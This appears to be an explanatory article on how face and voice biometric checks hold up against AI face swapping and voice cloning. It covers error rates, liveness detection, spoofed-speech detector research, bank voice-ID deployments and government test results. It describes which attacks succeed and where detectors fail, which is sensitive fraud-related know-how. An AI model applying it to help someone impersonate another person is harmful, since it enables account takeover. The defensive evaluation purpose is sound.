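# Identity checks that hold up when AI can copy faces and voices

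## What a biometric check proves and what AI copying changes

Biometric recognition means recognising people automatically by a bodily or behavioural trait, such as the face, voice, fingerprint, iris or typing rhythm. It is used to unlock phones, open doors in airports and office buildings, and check the identity of bank customers whom staff never meet. Every check compares a fresh measurement of the trait with an earlier record and returns a yes or a no. A yes means that the data reaching the comparison software resembled the record closely enough, which does not by itself prove that the right person was there.

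The difference between those two statements mattered less when only a sculptor or a gifted mimic could copy someone convincingly. Generative AI can now make a moving face from a single photograph and a speaking voice from a few seconds of recording, so anyone who chooses or evaluates an identity check has to account for that difference.

### From a camera image to a yes or no

When a bank customer sets up face login on a phone, the camera photographs her and a neural network converts the photograph into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The system stores her list as a *template* to compare with later samples. At each login, the camera takes a new picture, the software finds the face in it, and the network computes a new embedding. The software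 then scores how similar the new embedding is to the template and logs her in if the score reaches a preset threshold. A voice check follows the same steps with a microphone.

A common score is cosine similarity. For a template *a* and a new embedding *b*, it is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. The result lies between −1 and 1. Real embeddings often hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the customer's template is (0.8, 0.6) and today's picture gives (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length 1, so the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger whose picture gives (0, 1) scores 0.60, so a threshold of 0.7 accepts the customer and rejects the stranger.

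Her two pictures differ because light, angle, expression and sensor noise all shift the numbers. A biometric system therefore has to judge whether two samples are close enough, whereas a password check requires an exact match. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's login rules for federal bodies, give this as one reason for restricting biometrics. The system's judgement can be wrong in two ways. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it wrongly rejects.

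Suppose a tester runs 100,000 comparisons between different people and 1,000 comparisons of people with themselves, and tries three thresholds (the figures are made up):

| Threshold | Different people accepted | FMR | Right people rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 100 of 100,000 | 0.1% | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 10 of 100,000 | 0.01% | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |

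A higher threshold rejects more strangers but also more genuine customers. Operators usually prefer a low FMR because a wrongly rejected customer can try again or use another method. NIST requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommends an FNMR below 5%. The last row of the table would satisfy both.

In the first row the two error rates are equal, at 1%. Researchers call this value the *equal error rate* (EER) and quote it because it summarizes a system in one number. It is a poor guide to how a system performs in service, where the threshold is normally stricter. Research on spoofed-speech detectors, software that tries to tell synthetic, converted or replayed speech from a live speaker, also reports EERs. The two errors there are accepting fake speech as live and rejecting live speech as fake, so an EER of 1% means something different for a detector than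 for a matcher.

The false match rate (FMR) is easily confused with the *false accept rate* (FAR) used in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login products. The FAR counts whole login transactions, which may each include several tries, while the FMR counts single comparisons.

### What a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 leaves out

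The different people in an FMR test make no attempt to look or sound like one another. Such a person is called a *zero-effort impostor*, which *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (2022) defines as someone who submits their own trait while trying to get in as somebody else. NIST's figure of 1 in 10,000 applies under this condition.

A thief who guesses at random has the same 1 in 10,000 chance against a four-digit PIN. Five tries raise the chance to about 1 in 2,000, which is why both PINs and face checks limit failed attempts. These odds don't apply to a thief who has watched the owner type the PIN. They don't apply to someone with a good copy of the customer's face either, and limiting attempts does little against a copy that matches the first time.

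The FIDO Alliance reproduces a note from the international biometrics vocabulary that comparisons between different people "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors". NIST's first reason for limiting biometrics is that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation. Even so, *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes the zero-effort impostor as the weakest possible adversary and finds that people widely take the false match rate measured with such impostors for the practical security level of face recognition. The best-known figure of this type is in Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, which gives a chance of less than 1 in 1,000,000 that a random person could unlock someone's phone. That figure depends heavily on the person being random, and Apple adds that the chance is higher for twins,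 siblings who look alike and children under 13.

An older experiment suggests how far a face matcher's false accept rate (FAR) can be from the rate at which it accepts copies. *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces* (2019) used three matchers to compare pictures of wax figures with pictures of the real people. In one test protocol, Face++ accepted about 92% of the wax faces at a threshold meant to give an FAR of 0.001%. VeriLook, a commercial product, accepted about 76% at a looser FAR of 0.1%. These matchers are old and the test left out liveness detection, so the percentages do not describe a current product, but the reason for them still applies. For Face++ and OpenFace, wax faces matched pictures of the real person almost as often as those pictures matched each other. No threshold can separate two groups whose scores overlap that much, and raising it would mostly lock out the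 real people.

### Faces and voices were never secrets

Faces and voices were not secret even before AI could copy them. NIST states that biometric characteristics are not secrets because anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on what they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris. People also expose their voices in calls, talks and posted videos. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* lists the eight types of secret used in authentication, including passwords, one-time codes and recovery codes, and none is a biometric trait.

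*Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud* (Schuckers, 2025) cites the security researcher Dorothy Denning, who wrote in 2001 that biometric security depends on liveness rather than secrecy. I can think of no better short statement of the case for biometrics. On this view, a stolen photograph is useless to a thief, but only as long as the system can tell a photograph from a person.

The other weakness is permanence. A customer can change a leaked password, but she can't change her face or voice, and she uses the same ones with every service. NIST notes that template protection schemes can make the stored biometric record revocable, like a password, but that few such products are available. Even these schemes replace only the record, and the customer's face remains as public as before.

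### What face swapping and voice cloning produce

*Face swapping* puts one person's facial identity onto a picture or video of another, keeping the second person's pose, expression, lighting and background. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from three related techniques. Face reenactment animates a given face with someone else's movements. Attribute editing changes general features but keeps the identity and expression. Whole-face synthesis generates a new face from noise. A fraudster can use swapping or reenactment to impersonate an existing customer, while a synthetic face is more useful for inventing one.

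The original deepfake technique needed separate training for each pair of people, as Li and colleagues recount, but current systems do not. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that swaps the identity from a source image into a video at 20 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card, with stable results for up to ten minutes. The earlier model it builds on ran at about 1.3 frames a second in the paper's tests. During training, a face-recognition network scores the generated face against the real one by cosine similarity, and the generator learns to raise that score. A login check computes the same kind of score, so the generator is trained to do very nearly what would pass the check. A bank's matcher will use a different network, though, so a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

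*Voice cloning* produces speech in a specific person's voice from any text the user supplies. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes openly released models that clone a voice from three seconds of speech and begin to speak after about a tenth of a second. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model that clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone. On a speaker-similarity scale of 0 to 100, its clones averaged 81.2, against 73.8 for genuine recordings of the same people, probably because a clone imitates one recording while a real voice varies between recordings. On speech recorded in everyday conditions, the clones scored slightly lower than the real recordings, at 77.3 against 79.3. The developers also used the same scoring network in the model's last training stages, which somewhat inflates the 81.2 average,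 although it was already 79.8 before those stages.

Whether a cloned voice passes a check depends on the verifier's own network and threshold, and on any spoofed-speech detector in front of them, so a similarity score is not an acceptance rate. But *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another cloning system, lists attempts to spoof speaker verification among the misuses the system may enable. Single tools are also beginning to combine face and voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) adapts a model that generates video with sound so that the person on screen speaks in a voice taken from a short recording.

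AI copies of faces and voices are cheap, and they can also respond to requests. Many checks ask a person to smile or read out a new phrase because a photograph or an old recording can't do so. A live face swap can smile on request because it follows the expressions of the person behind it, and a voice clone can read any phrase.

### Four questions and three points of attack

Anyone judging an identity check has four separate things to find out:

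1. Does the sample match the template?
2. Is a live person in front of the sensor?
3. Did the sample come from the real camera or microphone?
4. Can the holder replace the credential after a leak?

Schuckers treats the first two as the components that every biometric system needs. NIST's guidelines also cover the third. They recommend that the verifier establish the integrity of the sensor and the device containing it, for instance through *attestation*, a signed statement from a device about its hardware and the software it is running.

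Answering one question well does not answer the others. An impostor who shows his own face to an ordinary phone is alive and in front of a real camera, so he fails only the match. A deepfake video fed straight into an app may match the template and blink and smile like a living person, though no camera recorded it. A customer may pass the first three tests honestly even though a thief has a copy of her template.

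The attacks enter at different places along the path that the data takes:

```
face or voice
    |
    |  <--- PRESENTATION ATTACK: a photo, screen, mask
    |       or loudspeaker in front of the sensor
    v
camera or microphone
    |
    |  <--- INJECTION ATTACK: false images or sound
    |       in place of the sensor's output
    v
liveness detection and embedding
    |
    v
comparison  <---  stored template  --->  TEMPLATE THEFT:
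    |                                    an intruder copies
    v                                    the record
accept or reject
```

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the sensor a false trait. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), for example, tested faces printed on clothing. The defence is presentation attack detection (PAD), usually called *liveness detection*, which checks that a living person is in front of the sensor. An *injection attack* feeds false images or sound into the system in place of what the camera or microphone captured, which requires some control over the device or the software. The word "deepfake" describes the content, however it reaches the system. The same face-swapped video is a presentation attack when it plays on a screen held up to the camera and an injection attack when it replaces the camera's feed.

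In *template theft*, the intruder takes data out of the system instead of putting it in. The harm comes later, because an attacker can reconstruct a usable face or voice from some templates, a process called *template inversion*, and then submit it by either of the other two routes.

Three more error rates describe how well a system resists presentation attacks. *APCER* is the share of presentation attacks that liveness detection wrongly classes as genuine. *BPCER* is the share of genuine presentations that it wrongly classes as attacks. *IAPAR* is the share of impersonation attempts that pass the whole system, both liveness detection and matching. Suppose a laboratory shows a phone 200 masks of enrolled people, and liveness detection passes 20 of them. The APCER is 10%. If the matcher then accepts 12 of those 20, the IAPAR is 12 out of 200, or 6%, just under NIST's recommended limit of 7%.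 If liveness detection also rejects 30 of 1,000 real users, the BPCER is 3%.

In this example, 8 masks fooled the liveness check but were not good enough likenesses to pass the matcher. As likenesses improve, the matcher accepts nearly everything that the liveness check lets through, so the IAPAR rises from 6% towards the APCER of 10%, even though the product has not changed.

Buyers should also ask which attacks a laboratory tried. The FIDO Alliance defines IAPAR for one type of attack object at a time, so a good result against paper photographs does not show that a system can detect masks. None of the three rates covers injection, because the tests put objects in front of a working sensor. FIDO's laboratories have used deepfake videos in presentation attacks since 2023, but in May 2025 Schuckers still listed evaluating injection attack detection as future work for the certification programme.

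### Logging in and opening an account

The same selfie can serve two purposes with very different risks. When someone logs in, *authentication* shows that they are the account holder. When someone opens an account, *identity proofing* establishes who they are before the service issues any credential.

The FIDO Alliance certifies products for the two purposes under separate programmes. In its login programme, people's own devices store the biometric template and check them against it. A remote attacker with a perfect copy of a customer's face still lacks her phone. Most passkeys use this on-device check, in which the face or fingerprint only unlocks a cryptographic key. Some services instead compare faces or voices on a central server. NIST prefers comparison on the device because a central system exposes many people to attack at once.

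When someone opens an account, the service has no earlier template or known device to check against. The software compares the applicant's selfie with the portrait on an identity document, which it reads from a photograph of the document or from its chip. A fraudster therefore chooses the phone and supplies both the selfie and the document. A match shows that the two faces agree, but both could be forged, so the service has to establish separately that the document is authentic. FIDO tests that under a separate set of requirements. Many services use the same kind of check when a customer loses her phone and asks for her account back, so a thief who cannot get past a well-built login may apply for recovery instead.

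## Whether a voice can still serve as a credential

Banks and public agencies check voices mainly on the telephone. The call centre cannot see the caller and may know nothing about her phone, so it usually chooses between checking her voice and asking her questions about herself. Automated voice comparison is called *speaker verification*.

Customers enrol in one of two ways. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* prompts every caller to speak the same sentence, "At Schwab, my voice is my password". Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* describes a voice template that the bank builds while the customer talks to a representative. A fixed sentence used to give some protection against a thief who had only recorded the customer chatting, but it doesn't stop a thief who can clone the customer's voice.

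### Matching the speaker and detecting the fake

Speaker verification compares embeddings by cosine similarity, as face matching does. A person's voice changes from sentence to sentence, on a different handset or with a cold, so the network needs many recordings of each speaker in training. VoxCeleb, a common training collection, holds over a million utterances. This training teaches the network to tell people apart but not to tell a person from a machine, and cloning systems reproduce the features that distinguish one person from another.

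A spoofed-speech detector scores how live the speech sounds, regardless of who is speaking. It learns to do this from recordings that its makers labelled real or fake. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of caller that a complete system has to sort: the customer speaking live, another person speaking live, and a fake of the customer. The system should accept only the customer speaking live. The voice matcher is meant to catch the other person, and the detector is meant to catch the fake.

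The simplest arrangement gives each component its own threshold and requires the caller to pass both. Many research systems fuse the two scores into one instead. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM Tasks*, use this formula:

*S* = −log[(1 − ρ) · e^(−*m*) + ρ · e^(−*d*)]

Here *m* is the matcher's score, *d* is the detector's, and ρ sets how much weight the detector gets (0.5 in their system). The system first rescales both scores to log-likelihood ratios. A matcher score of 0 means the recording is equally likely whether the right person or someone else is speaking, and a score of 5 means it is about 150 times more likely if the right person is speaking. A customer who scores 5 on both gets a fused score of 5. A clone that scores 5 with the matcher and −5 with the detector gets about −4.3, where a plain average would give 0. The formula behaves roughly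 like taking the lower of the two scores, so a perfect likeness can't make up for obviously synthetic sound. But if the detector also gives the clone a 5, the fused score is 5 and the system accepts the clone.

Tan and colleagues train a single network for the whole task. It produces a separate score for each of the three kinds of caller, so an operator can see whether a caller was rejected as the wrong speaker or as synthetic speech.

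### How many clones a matcher accepts

Hong, Jiang and colleagues, of Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, tested both components in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026). They picked 50 Mandarin speakers, 25 men and 25 women, from a public speech collection and gave three open-source cloning systems 20 minutes of each person's real speech. Each system then produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person. Two of the systems, GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2, generate speech from text, while the third, RVC, converts a recording of one speaker to sound like another.

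The researchers used ECAPA-TDNN, a standard research network, as the matcher and trained it on VoxCeleb. They set its threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, NIST's limit for biometric systems.

| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

The matcher accepted clones from even the least successful system more than 4,000 times as often as its false match rate would suggest. As with the wax faces, a stricter threshold would not fix this, because two real recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, and the average Bert-VITS2 clone scores like an ordinary recording of the customer.

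The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the researchers tested one matcher that they had trained themselves, so the percentages don't describe any bank's product. They also didn't use a detector to screen the clones before the matcher. The experiment used 20 minutes of speech, which anyone with a podcast has published but plenty of bank customers have not. Hong and colleagues list half a minute to two minutes as enough for GPT-SoVITS, and the Qwen models can clone a voice from three seconds, but the experiment doesn't show how often clones from such short samples would pass.

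### A detector that met unfamiliar fakes

Hong and colleagues built their detector by combining XLS-R, a network pre-trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, with a classifier called AASIST. They trained it on real and fake speech from 30 of the 50 speakers, tuned it on ten and tested it on the remaining ten. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83%, compared with 1.4% to 12.4% for four other designs. This figure alone doesn't show that a bank could rely on the detector.

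The fakes in that test came from the same three systems as the fakes in the training data. The researchers then tried 326 other clips, 157 real and 169 synthetic, with the synthetic ones made by eight newer systems that were not in the training data. The EER rose to 24.84%. At the threshold that produces this rate, the detector accepts about a quarter of the fakes and rejects about a quarter of the live speakers. With so few clips, chance alone could move the figure by about seven points either way, which is too little to explain the gap from 0.83%.

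The detector's failures were concentrated among recent synthesis systems that reproduce natural rhythm and breathing. A change of language did much less damage. The detector was trained on Mandarin, and its EERs on two English test sets from 2021 were 3.48% and 4.59%. Background noise initially raised the EER to 16.24%, but it fell to 2.55% once the researchers added noise to the training data. Engineers can't simulate an unreleased synthesis system in advance the way they can simulate street noise.

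### ASVspoof 5

A test with 326 clips should not settle the matter alone. ASVspoof is a series of public competitions, held since 2015, in which teams build detectors and the organisers test them on fakes the teams have not seen. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the fifth, which drew 53 teams. The speech came from almost 2,000 people reading audiobooks on their own equipment, and the main detection test contained more than 540,000 fake utterances. None of the 16 attacks in the final test appeared in the training data. Seven were *adversarial*, meaning that the organisers had altered the fake speech to mislead the detector, the matcher or both.

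For complete systems, with matcher and detector together, the organisers combined the errors into one cost:

cost = 1.58 × (share of live customers rejected) + 0.16 × (share of other live speakers accepted) + 0.84 × (share of fakes accepted)

A perfect system scores 0, and a system that lets everyone in scores 1. Among teams restricted to the competition's own data and VoxCeleb2, a public collection of real speech, the best score was 0.28. Teams that could build on large pre-trained speech networks did far better. Their best score was 0.07, and the next four were between 0.11 and 0.14. A system would score about 0.07 if, for example, it rejected 2% of customers and accepted 1% of other speakers and 4% of fakes.

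That is the best published evidence in favour of voice. It comes from an elaborate system that fused a matcher with twelve detectors and faced attacks that were new to the detectors. Tan and colleagues tested single-network designs on the same data, and these scored between 0.58 and 0.60.

The 0.07 is better than a bank should expect, partly because the organisers computed it at the threshold that worked best on the test data, whereas a bank has to fix its threshold beforehand. This can matter a great deal. In the separate contest for detectors alone, the entry that best separated real from fake speech in the open condition would have either accepted every recording or rejected every recording at the threshold the organisers had set in advance. A simple rescaling of its scores largely fixed the problem, but anyone buying a detector should still ask for its error rates at a fixed threshold,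 measured on data that wasn't used to choose that threshold.

The other condition concerns *neural audio codecs*, which compress sound with a neural network and rebuild it at the receiving end. The organisers left these out of the test of complete systems. In the detector contest, where scores again run from 0 for a perfect detector to 1 for one that accepts everything, the neural codec Encodec caused more trouble than any other form of compression. Among teams restricted to the competition's data, the best scored 0.35 on speech that had passed through Encodec and the runner-up 0.55. Among teams using pre-trained networks, the top three scored below 0.2, but the median for the better half of entries was 0.26. Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as fake, because a neural codec rebuilds real speech in much the same way as a synthesis system generates fake speech, and it leaves similar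 traces. A detector that relies on those traces will flag honest callers.

Adversarial alteration also worsened results. In the test of complete systems without pre-trained networks, changes aimed at the matcher raised the median cost among the better half of entries by more than 0.1. Pre-trained networks greatly narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary fakes, though the adversarial ones generally remained harder to catch. The hardest attack for systems with pre-trained networks was YourTTS, a cloning model that anyone can download, which had a detection cost of 0.33 without any adversarial alteration. For teams without pre-trained networks, the hardest was MaryTTS, an old program that joins snippets of recorded speech, so skill at detecting the newest fakes evidently doesn't carry over to old ones.

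After the competition, four of the five leading teams in the open detector contest agreed to run their entries on other collections, using 3,000 real and 3,000 fake utterances from each. On ASVspoof 5 itself, their equal error rates were between 3.3% and 4.3%. On the other collections, every result was above 10% except one team's 6.85% on recordings of celebrities and politicians. The worst was 26.63%, on a set from 2019. These detectors were among the best in the field, and their results support those of the smaller test from Hong Kong.

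### More recent attempts at the same problem

Later in 2026, Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues found the same pattern in *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*. Their detector, trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data, had an EER of 0.56% on the matching test set, 25.43% on ASVspoof 5 and 42.07% on a collection named Fake-or-Real. Random guessing would give 50%.

Their other experiment helps to explain such collapses. The 2019 training data contains fakes from six systems, and the researchers retrained three detectors after leaving out two systems at a time. The EERs rose from 0.6–4.6% to 18–24% when one pair was left out, but stayed at 1.5–4.6% when another was. A detector's performance can therefore depend on whether its training data includes one or two particular kinds of fake, and a vendor may not know which ones matter until they are missing. Singh and colleagues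 propose a training order that reduces this dependence and improves overall results.

The fused system of Kurnaz and colleagues had the same problem in the WildSpoof competition. Its error score, on the measure used in ASVspoof 5, rose from 0.0515 on the first evaluation set to 0.2163 on the final one. The team suspects that the final set had harder or unfamiliar conditions but could not check, because the organisers had not yet released the answers.

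*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating an upper bound on the chance that a detector mistakes a given generator's speech for a real voice. The method runs many samples from the generator through the detector, and the bound holds with a confidence level that the tester chooses. This is more informative than an average over a benchmark, and it works even if the detector was never trained on that generator. However, the tester needs access to the generator, so the bound cannot cover generators that have not yet been released.

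### The US ban and the banks that carry on

In the final US guidelines of 2025, NIST states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". It still permits fingerprint, iris and face comparison under conditions. NIST regards codes sent by text message as weak but classes them as "restricted", so an agency may use them if it accepts the risk, offers an alternative and plans for a replacement. NIST makes no such exception for voice. Because it allows any biometric only in combination with a physical device, the ban excludes voice even as a second factor.

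The guidelines bind US federal bodies but not private banks, and several large banks have kept voice login. Chase offered it to most customers in June 2026, and Schwab still advertised its passphrase in May, in a text with a 2014 copyright notice. Fidelity, another US investment firm, was still enrolling callers in July. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, a ruling on a customer complaint, notes that Halifax uses voice recognition as one way of verifying customers. NatWest changed its legal basis for processing biometric data, such as voice or face, from consent to "legitimate interests" on 20 May 2026, according to Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users*. The change suggests that NatWest plans to keep using biometrics.

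Some organisations have only just started to adopt voice login. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union's *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* announced it for the beginning of 2026, in place of security questions or a password. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced the same feature for the company's call-centre software, with one-time passwords as an option.

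Amazon ended support for its call-centre product, Amazon Connect Voice ID, on 20 May 2026. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes a consultant who blames a lack of expertise and investment. Amazon also referred its customers to another seller of voice authentication, so its decision does not show that cloning has made the technology unreliable.

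In March 2023, a Guardian journalist got into their own account at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, using AI-generated audio of their voice and a customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database. YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* reports that the head of Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, defended voice recognition as "highly secure" and said that staff apply extra tests in unusual circumstances. At the time, 3.8 million Centrelink clients had enrolled their voices, as had 7.1 million taxpayers with the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). Both agencies still offered voice recognition in 2026. The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) describes how it enrols and verifies voices by phone, and the Australian Government Architecture, a federal technology catalogue, lists Centrelink's voiceprint as a way to avoid both the PIN and the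 security questions.

Some of what these organisations tell their customers is out of date. HSBC was still telling customers in the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man in July 2026 that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". The Hong Kong results contradict that as a general claim, although HSBC adds that its system helps to detect recordings and impersonators, and its detector may well do better than the published ones. Fidelity makes the narrower claim that a customer's voice print "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere". This refers to the stored template, which a thief with a cloned voice doesn't need.

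### Voice as one signal among several

There is still a respectable case for keeping voice checks, because without them many call centres would fall back on questions about the caller, whose answers thieves can steal or buy. The US Social Security Administration conceded in *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that identifying questions by phone are "no longer enough to prevent fraud". It linked about 40% of its direct deposit fraud to callers who changed someone's bank details. A voice check stops a thief who has only the answers. HSBC UK (2021) credited its voice system, used by 2.8 million customers, with preventing almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. That is the bank's own figure and predates today's cloning tools, but thieves who have only the answers still exist.

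How much protection a voice check adds depends on who is calling. The table shows the estimated chance that a caller who has passed every other check will also pass this one. The last two rows multiply Hong and colleagues' matcher and detector results, which assumes that clones with a good likeness are as easy to detect as others. The last row is rough because the researchers did not test the eight unfamiliar systems on the matcher.

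| Caller | Chance of passing the voice check | Live speakers the detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger using their own voice, matcher only | 0.01% | none (no detector) |
| A clone, matcher only | 43% to 83% | none (no detector) |
| A clone from a synthesis system the detector knows | 0.4% to 0.7% | 0.8% |
| A clone from an unfamiliar system | 11% to 21% | 25% |

Voice is an excellent second signal against a stranger and still a good one against last year's cloning software. Against a thief with a new system, it cuts the odds to between a fifth and a tenth, and only if the bank turns away a quarter of its honest callers. No bank would accept that, and a more lenient setting would let more clones through. Thieves can also call again. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance, at least one of three calls would succeed 82% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some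 voices are easier to clone than others, but repeated tries clearly help. Staff can't make up the difference by ear, because human listeners can no longer distinguish the best synthetic speech from real speech, as Wang and colleagues note.

The argument for using voice as one signal among several also assumes that the other signals stay in place, which they often don't. Chase presents Voice ID as a way to reduce the need for security questions, and Centrelink's voiceprint replaces the PIN. Santander checks both the customer's voice and the number they call from, according to FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*, but these checks replace the personal and security numbers that callers used to key in. NIST warns that a phone number can be moved to another SIM card or network. Schwab and Chase ask for a PIN or further answers before riskier requests, which is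 sounder, provided that those requests include changes to a phone number or bank details.

A voice mismatch is still worth acting on, because most impostors will not sound like the customer unless they have cloned her voice. But a match is weak evidence when the caller may have used a clone, and it should never be the reason for skipping another check. A bank that followed this rule would lose most of the convenience it bought the system for. Chase seems to be preparing to rely less on voice. American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes* reports that the bank is working on defences against fake voices on incoming calls and has begun to introduce passkeys for signing in and resetting passwords.

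## Choosing and testing face liveness detection

A camera gives an identity check more to examine than a telephone line, which carries only sound. It records light, surroundings and movement, which liveness detection uses to tell a living face from a photograph, a screen or a mask. NIST requires liveness detection in any federal login system that recognises faces, but only recommends it for fingerprints and irises. Products vary widely in how well they detect fakes. In recent US government tests, a few stopped every attack, while one missed 88% of the printed photographs and screens that testers showed it.

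### What the software or sensor measures

*Passive* liveness detection uses a neural network to examine an ordinary photograph or short video for traces of a copy, such as the texture of printed paper, the pixel pattern of a screen or the edge of a mask. The customer doesn't have to do anything special. The check works with any camera, takes a few seconds, and can run on a server much later. But a dim room or a poor camera can hide the traces.

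The network may also learn to rely on the wrong cues. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested passive software on pictures of people holding a photo or tablet up to the camera, and then on zoomed-in versions that left out the hands and frame. Error rates rose for every algorithm, and rose greatly for some. Some of the software had evidently been detecting the tablet's frame more than the false face.

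*Active* liveness detection checks for a response to a prompt. Some products tell the customer to blink or turn their head. Others flash colours from the phone's screen in random order and check that the face reflects them. Remote services especially need such checks because, as the survey *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out, an attacker at home can try repeatedly, cheaply and in private.

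Asking people to move is much less useful now that attackers can swap faces live, and someone in a mask can turn their head too. Checking how a face reflects coloured light from the screen is a harder test. The FIDO Alliance counts this reflection among the responses that an attacker would struggle to produce on the spot, but expects the test to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers. Strong daylight can make the screen's light hard to detect, and any request takes time and confuses some customers.

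*Hardware-based* liveness detection uses sensors that an ordinary camera lacks. A depth sensor measures the distance to many points on the face, so a photograph or a screen shows up as flat. A near-infrared camera records how a surface reflects light that people can't see, and it works in the dark. It is much harder to pass these checks with a picture, however lifelike. Masks and wax heads also have depth, so depth alone does not prove that a face is alive. A larger problem for banks is that many customers' phones don't have these sensors. Ngan and colleagues consider hardware-based detection suited to places where the operator controls the capture device, such as a border gate or an office door. They did not test it, and there is far less comparative evidence for it than for software-based detection.

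A product's label does not reliably show which of these methods the product uses. In the US government tests, a system counts as active if it needs some action by the user or the hardware (Paravision, 2025). Yet the system with the best attack detection in the latest active test requires no gestures, and its maker calls it "entirely passive".

### The 2026 rally results

That test was part of the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at its Maryland Test Facility in 2025. Other tracks covered documents and selfie matching, which matter when someone opens an account. The liveness results, published in March 2026, cover six active and twelve passive systems, which makes them the best current comparison of commercial products.

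The testers recruited 645 volunteers and used three phones, the iPhone 14, Samsung Galaxy S22 and Google Pixel 7. Paravision (2026), one of the companies tested, describes three classes of attack. Class A covers cheap attacks, such as printouts and replays on a screen. Class B takes moderate effort and includes masks and cut-out photographs. Class C requires specialised hardware or more expensive methods. The published APCER is the share of attacks that a system misses. Incode, another entrant, explains that this figure is for the worst type of attack within the worst class, rather than an average. A system that stops everything except one kind of mask therefore gets the score for that mask. This is the right way to report it, because an attacker who knows the weak spot will exploit it.

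Passive systems were much better at admitting customers than at stopping attackers. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the twelve met the threshold for BPCER, the share of genuine presentations rejected, but only Paravision's met the threshold for attacks. Among the six active systems, two met the threshold for genuine users and three met the one for attacks. These are the three strongest results:

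| System | Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds of computing |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds for the whole check |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the whole check |

Idemia's system was the only active one to meet every threshold. Identy.io missed the 5% limit on rejected users by one percentage point, and only on iPhones. On Android phones it rejected 3.4%, according to the company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). At the published rates, Identy.io would turn away 60 of 1,000 genuine customers and Idemia 48. Out of 100 attacks of the type that each handles worst, Identy.io would miss none and Idemia about three. A bank that loses money on every successful fraud might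 sensibly prefer Identy.io, even though it failed the government's criteria, provided that the 12 extra customers it turns away can try again.

Paravision's results are better than Idemia's in every column, but the comparison favors Paravision because the passive systems processed pictures that the testers had already taken, while the active systems had to guide real people through the whole capture. A customer who couldn't get her face into the frame could count against an active system but not against a passive one. Paravision also says its software is about ten times faster than the best active system, but that compares the time a computer takes to process a finished picture with the time a person takes to complete the entire check. This objection applies less to the APCER, and Paravision's 1.7% on the worst attack type is excellent for software that uses only an ordinary image.

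It was also exceptional. Paravision says the next-best passive system had eight times its own attack error, or roughly 14%. Biometric Update describes two of the other eleven as close to the threshold, which seems too favorable if the better of the two missed one attack in seven.

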